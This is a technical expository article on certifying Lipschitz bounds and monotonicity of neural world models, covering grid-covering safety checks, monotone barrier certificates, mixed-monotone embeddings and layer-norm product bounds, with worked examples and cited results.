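# Certifying Lipschitz constants and monotonicity of learned neural world models

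## World models, Lipschitz constants and monotonicity

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Robots and other automatic controllers use world models to compare possible actions before taking one, and engineers use them as simulators. The model is often a neural network trained on recorded transitions, and its behaviour on states absent from the recordings is hard to predict. Testing helps but covers only the states tested. For some properties, engineers can produce a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds for every input in a stated region. Two such properties are a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and monotonicity, which means that raising certain inputs never lowers certain outputs.

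The term "world model" is used loosely. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its standard form as a state-transition model, which takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state or a sequence of future states. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, defines the term by function and leaves the kind of state open, so a state may consist of pixels, learned features, objects or physical variables. Many of the models now used in robotics predict video, but the examples below use physical variables, such as temperatures and joint angles, because they are easier to reason about. Hou and colleagues also write the prediction as a probability distribution over futures. The model here is a deterministic network, because it is simplest to prove theorems about a function with one output for each input.

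### The model, the environment and the error

The model predicts the next state x' = f(x, u) from the current state x and the action u. The real system follows x' = F(x, u). No one has a formula for F, and recorded transitions are the only direct evidence of it. The model's error is f − F, and its size at a given state and action is the one-step error.

The true rule F, the model f and the error f − F are all functions of the same inputs, and it is easy to prove a property of one and then assume it holds for another. Suppose F(x) = x and f(x) = x + 5. Both change by one unit per unit of input, so the error is constant, but the model is wrong by 5 everywhere. Now let f(x) = −x. The model still changes by one unit per unit of input, but in the opposite direction to F, so the error, −2x, changes by two. Both models are equally smooth, so the smoothness of f can't be used to tell which is better.

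In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) distinguish the three when planning for a robot arm and a quadrotor. They reverse the notation used here, writing f for the real system and g for the network. They most need to know how fast the error can change, because that determines how far from the training data the model can be trusted. They estimate this rate from samples because the error is the difference between the network and the real system, and the real system is unknown.

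### Lipschitz constants

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of f, L_f for short; any larger number is a valid but looser bound. If L_f is 2 and two states lie 0.1 apart, the model's predictions for them differ by at most 0.2. A safety check at one state therefore carries over, with a margin, to a small cell of states around it.

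The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector, and the constant depends on which norm the user picks. Suppose a room's temperature an hour from now is 0.9T + 0.5u, where T is the present temperature in degrees, u is the heating power in kilowatts and the outdoor air is at zero. If the size of an input change is the larger of its two components, the Lipschitz constant is 1.4, because raising both inputs by one unit raises the output by 0.9 + 0.5. The constant is about 1.03 with the ordinary Euclidean length and 0.9 with the sum of the two components. It also depends on the units. Measuring power in watts lowers the 1.4 to 0.9005. A Lipschitz constant is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and units. The constant also depends on which inputs may vary. If the heating power is fixed, it is 0.9 under all three norms.

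A global Lipschitz constant holds for all possible inputs, while a local one holds only within a stated region. The function x² has no finite global constant, since it grows steeper without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 its constant is 2. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that standard self-attention, the core operation of transformer networks, is also not globally Lipschitz, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input. For a network that applies it to unbounded inputs, only a local certificate is possible. Networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, always have a finite global constant. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, so it is more useful for a system that stays within a known operating range.

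Most methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant use the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a small step. On a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region. The constant cannot be larger than this because the change in f along the straight line from x to y is the sum of many small changes, each at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of its step. It also cannot be smaller, because a tiny step from the point where the norm is largest, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, changes f by almost exactly that norm times the length of the step.

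A U-shaped corridor shows why convexity matters. Two points on either side of the dividing wall are close together, but the path between them inside the corridor is long, so a function with a small gradient can still take very different values at the two points. A smaller complication is that ReLU networks have kinks, where the Jacobian doesn't exist. The kinks have zero volume, and *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) uses Rademacher's theorem to take the maximum of the Jacobian norm over the remaining points.

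### Estimates and certificates

Computing the Jacobian at many sampled inputs and keeping the largest norm gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the true constant is at least as large as any sampled value. A safety argument requires an upper bound. If the true constant is 17 and a safety argument is based on 10, some pair of states violates the assumed limit.

Those numbers are close to a real case. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs, few enough to search on a fine grid. The grid search found a slope of 17.1, while the value from the dataset was 10.04 and simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, stopped at 5.77. They consider grid search practical up to about five inputs. The state of a seven-joint robot arm already has fourteen values, an angle and a speed for each joint.

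Statistical methods can raise the estimate. Knuth and colleagues fit a distribution to the largest slopes in repeated samples, estimate its upper end point and add a confidence margin. The result exceeds the true constant with a probability the user chooses, though this guarantee holds strictly only in the limit of infinitely many samples. There may be no better method for F, but a bound for f can be proved because all its weights can be inspected.

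Software can also compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the automatic differentiation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, returns 2 at zero. They also prove that for almost every choice of weights, the chain rule gives a result within the correct set of slopes, so the problem matters more for proofs than in practice.

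One of Scaman and Virmaux's algorithms computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by maximising over the possible slopes of the neurons. Brute force is feasible only for layers of about 20 neurons or fewer, so they use a greedy search for wider layers. The greedy result was within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could compare the two. But a search that misses the maximum returns too small a number, and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objects that the greedy bound may therefore fall below the true constant. The greedy bound is probably a good estimate, but it is not a certificate.

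Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two layers of weights, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. The difficulty arises because each ReLU neuron has slope 0 or 1 depending on the input. The Jacobian therefore depends on which neurons are on, and a layer of n neurons has up to 2^n on-off patterns. Finding the pattern whose Jacobian has the largest norm is as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

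Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a very loose approximation ratio, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) supports the same practical conclusion without that hypothesis. It shows that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in every p-norm, the family that includes the three ways of measuring the room above, and that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. These results rule out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, which is unproved but widely believed.

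Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case, so a method that is fast on every network must return a loose bound on some of them. A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of regions, which can in principle be checked one by one. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d). This is manageable for a shallow network that models a room with two inputs, but there are too many regions to check for most robots.

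### Monotone maps

A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the Jacobian, while monotonicity concerns the signs of its entries. Monotonicity is defined using an order on states, where x ≤ y means that every coordinate of x is at most the corresponding coordinate of y. Many pairs of states are unordered. For example, if a house's two rooms are at 18 and 20 degrees in one state and at 20 and 18 in another, neither state is ≤ the other.

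A map is monotone if it preserves this order. Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, classify systems by the inputs in which they are monotone. A system is state monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x, u) ≤ f(y, u) for every fixed action u. It is control-state monotone if x ≤ y and u ≤ v together imply f(x, u) ≤ f(y, v). For a differentiable map, the test is whether every partial derivative with respect to the relevant inputs is at least zero. The room above has slopes 0.9 and 0.5 in its two inputs, so a warmer room now, or more heating, never makes the room cooler an hour later.

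A map that satisfies the condition for only some of its inputs is partly monotone. This is the usual case in practice, since inputs such as the hour of the day have no natural direction in which temperature should rise. Changing the sign of a variable often restores monotonicity. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), on the thermal modelling of buildings, counts cooling power as negative heating, so that a higher value always means a warmer building. Changing signs does not work for a mass on a spring. Moving the mass to the right lowers its next velocity, while a higher velocity moves it further right, and flipping the sign of either variable only moves the minus sign from one relation to the other.

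A world model predicts in discrete steps, so monotonicity in the state requires every entry of its state Jacobian to be non-negative, including those on the diagonal. The continuous-time test, as in *Monotone Control Systems*, is weaker because it allows negative diagonal entries, so a room may lose heat faster when it is warmer. If one discrete step is monotone in both state and action, then any number of steps is too, because each step preserves the order, so extra heating now cannot lower any later prediction.

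If f is state monotone and a ≤ x ≤ b, then f(a, u) ≤ f(x, u) ≤ f(b, u). A verifier can therefore bound the network's predictions over an entire box of states with only two evaluations and without a Lipschitz constant.

The gap between f and F is just as wide here. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, trained an LSTM, a type of network for time series, on data from a real building. It had a lower training error than the physically constrained network they propose, but it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. They attribute this to the data, which contain almost no examples of cooling in winter or heating in summer. The LSTM thus violated the thermodynamics that the building obeys. A designer can also make the opposite error by forcing a network to be monotone when the real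 system is not.

### Guarantees relative to a model

Interest in such proofs comes partly from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in AI systems used where failure would be dangerous. Its framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds relative to the world model, and adds that the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Certifying the Lipschitz constant of a neural network f fitted to data does not establish that f meets this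 condition. The certificate helps the verifier reason about f, but showing that conclusions about f hold in the world requires a separate argument.

How useful these certificates are therefore depends partly on how tight they are. A bound a thousand times larger than the true constant is still correct, but it forces a verifier to check an enormous number of tiny cells or to reject safe plans. Their usefulness also depends on what a certificate about f establishes about F, given that no finite set of recorded transitions can by itself limit what F does between them.

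## Extending a safety check to the states between the checked ones

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an action is safe from every state in some region. The model predicts the next state from each state x, and a harm score h(x) rates that prediction. The score might be the predicted temperature minus the highest temperature the equipment tolerates, so that a positive score means damage. Even if h is negative at every state tested, it could be positive somewhere between two of them. A Lipschitz bound or a proof of monotonicity can rule this out, but only for harms that the engineer can compute from the model's variables.

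### Covering a region with cells

Divide the region into cells and let r be the greatest distance from a cell's centre c to any point of the cell. If L is a Lipschitz bound on h, every state x in the cell satisfies

h(x) ≤ h(c) + L·r.

A cell is therefore safe if the score at its centre is −L·r or lower, and the region is safe if every cell passes. Since h is the harm score applied to the model's output, L can be the product of a bound on L_f and a Lipschitz bound on the score. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise starts from separate constants for the dynamics and the function that measures safety. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the same argument to prove that nearby trajectories of a system converge, and *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled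 Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses it to check that a repaired safety certificate is compatible with the original where the two meet.

The computation required grows with the number of cells. Suppose the state has n variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one variable, so that the cells are cubes. If L is 2 and the score at every centre is −0.1 or lower, the radius can be 0.1/2 = 0.05, which makes each cell 0.1 wide. This gives 10 cells along each axis and 10^n in all, or a million for six variables.

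If the true constant is 2 but the best provable bound is 4, the cells must be half as wide, which multiplies their number by 2^n for n variables. For six variables, the count rises from 1 million to 64 million. For the fourteen variables of a seven-joint robot arm, it rises from 10^14, already too many to check, to more than 10^18. If the action may vary too, each of its components adds another dimension to the grid.

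The choice of norm also affects how many states must be checked. In Euclidean distance, the corner of an n-dimensional cube of half-width r lies r√n from the centre, so the check at the centre needs a larger margin for the same Lipschitz constant. Preciado bounds the slope along each coordinate separately, multiplies each bound by the cell's half-width along that coordinate, and adds the results. The required margin is never larger than the Euclidean one, and cells can be long in directions that hardly affect the score.

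A failed check doesn't show that the region is unsafe. If the highest score anywhere is −0.08, every state is safe, but a check that requires −0.1 or lower at each cell's centre may reject some cells. Preciado proves that a fine enough grid always succeeds if the highest score is strictly below zero, and that the number of points needed per axis grows in proportion to L divided by the distance from that score to zero. If the highest score is exactly zero, the proof doesn't guarantee that any finite grid will work. A verifier must also allow for rounding error, and Preciado's rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction so that it can't turn a failure into a pass.

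Using equal cells everywhere is wasteful when most of the region is far from danger. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, describes adaptive grids as an alternative. An adaptive grid can start with large cells and split only those that fail the check. This can save a lot of work, but the work still grows with dimension. In a robot-arm experiment, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) found that choosing samples adversarially used them more efficiently but did not remove that growth. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) combines a grid with improved Lipschitz bounds and tests the method mainly on systems with two state variables. In a preliminary test with four variables, the method finished within 90 minutes for only five of ten random seeds.

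All of this concerns f. Covering the real system F in the same way would require a Lipschitz constant for F, which may not exist. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives the example of an object hitting a wall, which abruptly changes its motion.

### Checking one corner of a box

If the model is state monotone and the harm score never falls when a state variable rises, then h is monotone too. For every state x in a box with bottom corner a and top corner b,

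h(x) ≤ h(b).

One evaluation at b covers the whole box, however large it is. If b passes, every state in the box is safe. The bound is also exact because b belongs to the box. A failure at b therefore means that the model predicts harm from a state in the box, whereas a failed cell in a Lipschitz grid may contain no such state.

For a linear model with an exactly known Lipschitz constant, the corner check is no more accurate than the centre check. In the room from the previous section, the next temperature is 0.9T + 0.5u. If the room is between 18 and 22 degrees and the heating is at 2 kilowatts, the top corner gives 0.9 × 22 + 1 = 20.8 degrees. The centre gives 19, and adding 0.9 × 2 for the distance to the edge also gives 20.8. If the Lipschitz bound is twice the true constant, the centre check gives 22.6, while the corner check still gives 20.8. The corner check is also better when the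 model's slope varies across the box, because the centre check uses the steepest slope throughout.

The condition on the harm score amounts to requiring that the set of unsafe states be upper closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe state in the order is also unsafe. Overheating meets this condition, since warming any room of an overheated house doesn't make it safe. With excessive cold, unsafe states stay unsafe as they get colder, so the engineer can check the bottom corner instead. Checking the corners can miss harm that occurs only in the middle of a range. Suppose a pump vibrates dangerously between 40 and 50 turns per second, and the model predicts 30 from the bottom corner of a box and 60 from the top. Both predictions are safe, but a continuous model must predict a dangerous speed from some state in between.

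In such cases the verifier can still use both corners to enclose the predictions in a box and test whether that box touches the unsafe set. This is the smallest box that contains the predictions, but it may also contain states the model never predicts. For example, if two rooms with an open door between them always end up at the same temperature, the predictions lie on a diagonal line, but the box around them includes states with one room hot and the other cold.

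### Barrier certificates for monotone systems

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) extends the corner argument from the next state to unlimited time, for systems that can be queried only through a simulator. It uses a barrier certificate, a function B on states with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. B is at most γ at every initial state and at least η at every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most δ at one state, it is also at most δ at the next. B therefore stays at or below δ along every trajectory from an initial state, so none of these trajectories reaches an unsafe state.

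Their main theorem is that a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate. If the certificate exists, the system is safe by the argument just given. To prove the converse, they take the reachable states of a safe system and add every state below any of them. They let B equal γ inside this enlarged set and η + 1 outside it. B is monotone because the set contains everything below its members. The set contains no unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would itself be unsafe. The system also cannot leave the set, because if x lies below a reachable state y, the successor of x lies below the successor of y, which is also reachable. Searching only monotone functions therefore excludes no safe system.

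When B and the dynamics are both monotone, the verifier can divide the state space into boxes and check the conditions only at their corners. It tests B at the top corner of each initial box and at the bottom corner of each unsafe box. For every other box, it must show that if B is at most δ at the bottom corner, then B is at most δ at the successor of the top corner. This is stricter than necessary because it compares the lowest state in the box with the successor of the highest, so a large box can fail even when the system is safe.

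Alavi and colleagues reduce this loss by looking K steps ahead. If B stays at or below δ for K successive states on the trajectory from the bottom corner, then B must be at or below δ after K steps on the trajectory from the top corner. This gives a congested road, for instance, time to clear. The check on the initial states must also be stronger, with B at most γ for the first K states of their trajectories.

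The certificate is a neural network that is monotone by construction. Its training loss is zero only if every corner condition holds, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid, provided the dynamics are also monotone. Training may never reach zero loss, in which case the algorithm refines the boxes and tries again.

According to the abstract, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the dimension n. The theorem behind this claim assumes that the number of boxes covering the state space, the initial set and the unsafe set doesn't depend on n, and that the limits on refinement, training and K are fixed. The benchmarks don't quite meet these assumptions, because their unsafe sets consist of states in which at least one variable exceeds a threshold, and covering such a set takes at least n boxes, one for each variable. Those boxes need no simulator queries, however, so the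 number of queries stays manageable. Every sample count reported for the method in the two main benchmark tables equals n + 3K + 1.

The largest benchmark is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators wired like a power-grid test case. With K = 2, the method found a controller and a certificate in 787 seconds on a laptop, using 13,666 samples. Another benchmark is a road of 1,000 segments. Each segment's traffic density lies between 0 and 50, starts at 5 or less, and is unsafe above 40. The method certified the road for every permitted inflow in 542 seconds, but with K = 50,000 and 151,001 samples. In a model of ribosomes moving along a strand of genetic material, doubling the number of sites from 500 to 1,000 required doubling K from 2,500 to 5,000 and nearly quadrupled the running time, to about four hours.

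Alavi and colleagues compared their method with Fossil 2.0, which searches for counterexamples to a proposed certificate, and with an earlier method by Anand and Zamani that uses a Lipschitz grid. All three succeeded on a population model with two species, but the new method needed 9 samples and the Lipschitz grid needed a million. With three species or more, Fossil 2.0 did not finish within 12 hours. The Lipschitz grid also did not finish for three, five or ten species, even with 64 million samples, and it ran out of memory at 50. These failures are consistent with the cell counts above, but neither baseline uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of assuming it.

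Monotonicity alone doesn't remove the need for a fine grid. On a road with two segments, four boxes were enough when K was 100, and training took 0.05 seconds. When K was 1, the same four boxes failed, and the method needed 103,000, about as many as in a 320 by 320 grid. Much of the saving therefore comes from simulating far ahead.

The method assumes, without proof, that the simulated system is monotone. For some of the benchmarks, Alavi and colleagues derive monotonicity by hand from equations that the algorithm is not given. The oscillators, for example, are monotone if the time step multiplied by the coupling strength is at most 1. For an unknown system, they rely on prior knowledge, such as physical laws. Simulator queries can expose a violation, but no finite number of them can show that there is none. If the assumption is false, the certificate may be false too. *Trajectory-based Safety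 of Monotone Systems* (2026), which builds barrier certificates from recorded trajectories, has the same limitation. If a learned world model replaces the simulator, engineers can inspect its weights and try to prove that it is monotone.

### Embedding a non-monotone system in a monotone one

Changing the signs of its variables does not make the mass on a spring monotone, but each variable still affects the other in a fixed direction. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* that any such system is equivalent to a network of monotone parts, some of which receive their inputs with the sign reversed. They check each part at corners, but combining the results also requires a matrix inequality to hold.

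A more general approach embeds the system in a monotone one with twice as many variables. The lowest possible next velocity of the mass comes from combining its lowest present velocity with its highest present position, and the highest comes from combining its highest present velocity with its lowest present position. In general, this approach requires a decomposition function g(x, y) that equals f(x) when x = y, never decreases as x increases, and never increases as y increases. Every prediction from a state in the box between a and b then lies between g(a, b) and g(b, a).

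The state of the enlarged system is a pair of corners that defines a box, and each step computes the next pair. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) describes how such a system is monotone with respect to inclusion. If one box contains another at the start, it still contains it at every later time. A single trajectory of the enlarged system therefore bounds every trajectory of the original system that starts in the box. The unsafe set no longer has to be upper closed, because if a box touches it, so does every box that contains that box.

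Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, show how to construct g for any differentiable function whose partial derivatives are bounded. Where a derivative has a fixed sign, they use the appropriate corner of the box. Where it changes sign, they add a linear term to cancel the unwanted slope. For a function of one variable whose slope is never below −s, g(x, y) = f(x) + s(x − y) is a decomposition function. The upper bound on the box [a, b] is then f(b) + s(b − a), which has the same form as the Lipschitz bound on a cell, with a slope multiplied by a distance. They acknowledge that this replaces the problem of bounding the function with that of bounding its derivatives. For a neural network that is not monotone, the embedding therefore requires much the same slope bounds as the covering argument.

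*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses a simple function to show how loose the bounds from a difference of two monotone functions can be. As x goes from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its values span an interval of length 1. Writing it as one such difference gives bounds of −2 and 2, an interval of length 4. Another gives −1 and 1, an interval of length 2. The paper proves that no such difference can give an interval shorter than the function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, which here is 2. Penalising the interval's width during training brought the paper's networks within 0.5% of this limit without loss of accuracy.

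Abate and colleagues cite a result that every discrete-time system has an exact decomposition function, which gives the smallest possible box after one step. But evaluating it requires finding the highest and lowest predictions over the box, which is the problem the embedding was supposed to solve.

Even if each step computes the smallest box containing the image of the previous box, the boxes can become very loose over several steps. With suitable units and no friction, the position and velocity of a mass on a spring trace a circle, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size. A tilted square doesn't fit in an upright box of the same width, so the box must grow, and the next step starts from the larger box. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the growth per step as |cos θ| + |sin θ| for a turn of θ. After eight turns of 45 degrees, the true square is back where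 it started, but a box that began 0.1 wide is 1.6 wide. Smaller steps make the growth worse, and with one-degree turns the box is about 480 times too wide after a full circle.

This is called the wrapping effect, and minus signs cause it. If each step of a linear system multiplies the state by a matrix A, each step also multiplies the box widths by |A|, which is A with every minus sign removed. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) examines systems that settle to a fixed point while the computed intervals grow without limit, because A shrinks states in the long run and |A| does not. A monotone linear system has no minus signs to remove, so its boxes grow only as fast as the system itself. The effect also occurs inside neural networks. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that boxes passed from layer to layer can grow exponentially even if every layer preserves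 lengths.

Dividing the starting box into smaller ones reduces the looseness, but the number of boxes grows with dimension, as in a Lipschitz grid. In the rotation example, *Covers for Initial Value Problem* also needed more boxes over time to keep the same accuracy. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) changes coordinates so that the boxes become slanted and fit the true set more closely. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) records approximately how each predicted variable depends on the starting state, so that errors that cancel in the real calculation can also cancel in the bound. The method is fast enough to plan with learned models while a robot is moving, and Shen and Chou tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

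## Layer norms: multiplied after training or fixed during it

A Lipschitz grid requires a provable bound on L_f. The simplest one, the product bound, multiplies the norms of the layers. Engineers can compute it for a finished network, or limit the norms during training so that the product can't exceed a chosen value.

### The product bound

A feed-forward network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of biases, and an activation function such as ReLU then acts on each component separately. For three linear layers, the chain rule gives the Jacobian

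J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that contain the slopes of the activations at x. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and the norms of D₁ and D₂ are at most 1 because ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1. Therefore

L_f ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reaches the same bound without derivatives, so it doesn't matter that ReLU has no derivative at zero. The proof follows the difference between two inputs through the network. The biases cancel, each weight matrix stretches the difference by at most the matrix's norm, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

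A world model takes the state and the action together as input, so the product of the layer norms bounds its sensitivity to both. If the action is fixed, the verifier can delete the columns of W₁ that multiply it. This never raises the norm of W₁ and often lowers it.

### Computing the norm of a layer

With Euclidean distances, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. It equals the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. Algorithms approximate it iteratively, and a certificate needs an estimate that is never below the exact value.

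Power iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from below. It multiplies a random vector alternately by W and Wᵀ, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most, and returns the factor by which W stretches that vector. Gram iteration, from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW t times, squaring every singular value each time, so the largest soon dominates. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the 2^t-th root of that to undo the repeated squaring. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the result is an upper bound at every step.

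Suppose W stretches one direction by 2 and the perpendicular direction by 1, so its norm is 2. Power iteration, started halfway between the two directions, gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Both are accurate after two rounds, but only Gram iteration gives upper bounds on the norm.

Errors in this step can invalidate everything that follows. Tobler and colleagues found that an existing certifier for image classifiers had a bug that affected layers with small weights. When they repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the certifier's computed constants became far too small. The certifier approved nearly all of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of them.

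In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) describes a subtler problem. Computers round the numbers they calculate, and the rounding errors don't shrink as two inputs get closer together, so the computed outputs can differ by more than the Lipschitz bound allows. This hardly mattered for three ordinary image classifiers, and a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no false certificates. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in a layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. The Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on the biases, so it stayed the same, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. The remedy is to keep the bound from exact arithmetic and add a separate bound on the rounding error.

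### A small test network

A network with one input and four neurons shows how loose the product can be:

g(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x−9) − ReLU(x−10).

g rises from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0, stays flat until x = 9, rises from 1 to 2 between x = 9 and x = 10, and is flat after that. Its steepest slope is 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its first-layer weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and its second-layer weights are (1, −1, 1, −1). Both vectors have Euclidean length 2, so the product bound is 2 · 2 = 4.

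The slope could reach 4 only if the slopes of all four neurons added up, but two neurons have negative output weights and can only subtract. The largest slope any on-off pattern could produce is 2, with the first and third neurons on and the other two off. That pattern never occurs, because the third neuron is on only for inputs above 9, where the second is also on.

### Why the product is loose

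Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, trace the looseness to several causes, including the biases. In g, the biases keep the two steep regions apart. If they were 1 and 0 rather than −9 and −10, both rises would occur between −1 and 0 and the true constant would be 2. A method that uses only the weights can't distinguish the two networks, so it can't certify less than 2 for g. The effect grows with more neurons. Kuang and colleagues construct a network with d hidden neurons and a product bound of d, and move its true constant from 0 to d/2 by changing only the biases.

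Dead neurons can also make the product bound too large. A ReLU neuron is dead if its input is never positive, so it always outputs zero. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always zero, but the product bound is a million.

The third cause is bad scaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to one neuron of g raises the product bound from 4 to about 173, and larger factors raise it without limit. The bound is also too high when layers cancel each other. If one layer doubles the first variable and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, but the product of their norms is 4.

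Bad scaling is the easiest of these to repair, because a verifier can rescale the neurons to make the product as small as possible. Every positive rescaling gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early gives a looser bound but still a correct one. Kuang and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rescaling lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A layer-by-layer semidefinite method, which also uses the slope restriction of ReLU, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved slightly more than half of that reduction in about a ninth of the time.

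Rescaling can't tighten the bound for g, because its neurons are already balanced. The remaining gap can be very large for large networks. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the product was from 100 to more than 10^20 times too large.

### Training against the product

Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same function, and ordinary training does not favor those with a small product of layer norms. Kuang and colleagues argue that penalizing the product does favor them. They prove this in a simplified case, a stack of square linear layers that together must compute the identity. The product is smallest when each layer stretches all directions equally, and it then equals the true Lipschitz constant, 1.

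They combine the penalty with an activation function that turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x). The squares of the two slopes, −sin x and cos x, add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change. It also makes biases unnecessary, because sin(x + b) = cos b · sin x + sin b · cos x, so the weights on sin x and cos x can produce any shift. If two neurons cancel, their combined weights are zero and the norm is small. During training, the penalty's coefficient increases when the product is above the cap and decreases when it is below.

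Kuang and colleagues trained cosine-sine networks to classify MNIST digits at ten Lipschitz caps between 10 and 100 and compared them with four ReLU architectures derived from semidefinite bounds. The cosine-sine networks had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest caps, and one of the older architectures was best at the three tightest. Ordinary ReLU networks trained with the same penalty had six times the cosine-sine network's loss at a cap of 10, but they also beat all four architectures at the three loosest caps. The differences mattered little in practice, since test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every cap. The results show that the product bound can be a good training constraint even though it is a poor way to measure a network trained without it.

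### Limiting each layer

With a penalty, the engineer has to check afterwards whether the network meets the cap. The alternative is to limit each layer directly. Luo and colleagues describe spectral normalisation, which Miyato and others proposed in 2018 for image generators. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can stretch a difference. The projection of Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, is similar but leaves a matrix alone unless it exceeds its limit. After each training step it replaces W with

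W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

If a network's three layers have norms of at most c₁, c₂ and c₃, its Lipschitz constant is at most c₁c₂c₃. Spectral normalisation usually relies on power iteration, which underestimates the norm, so the final certificate should use a method whose estimates approach the norm from above.

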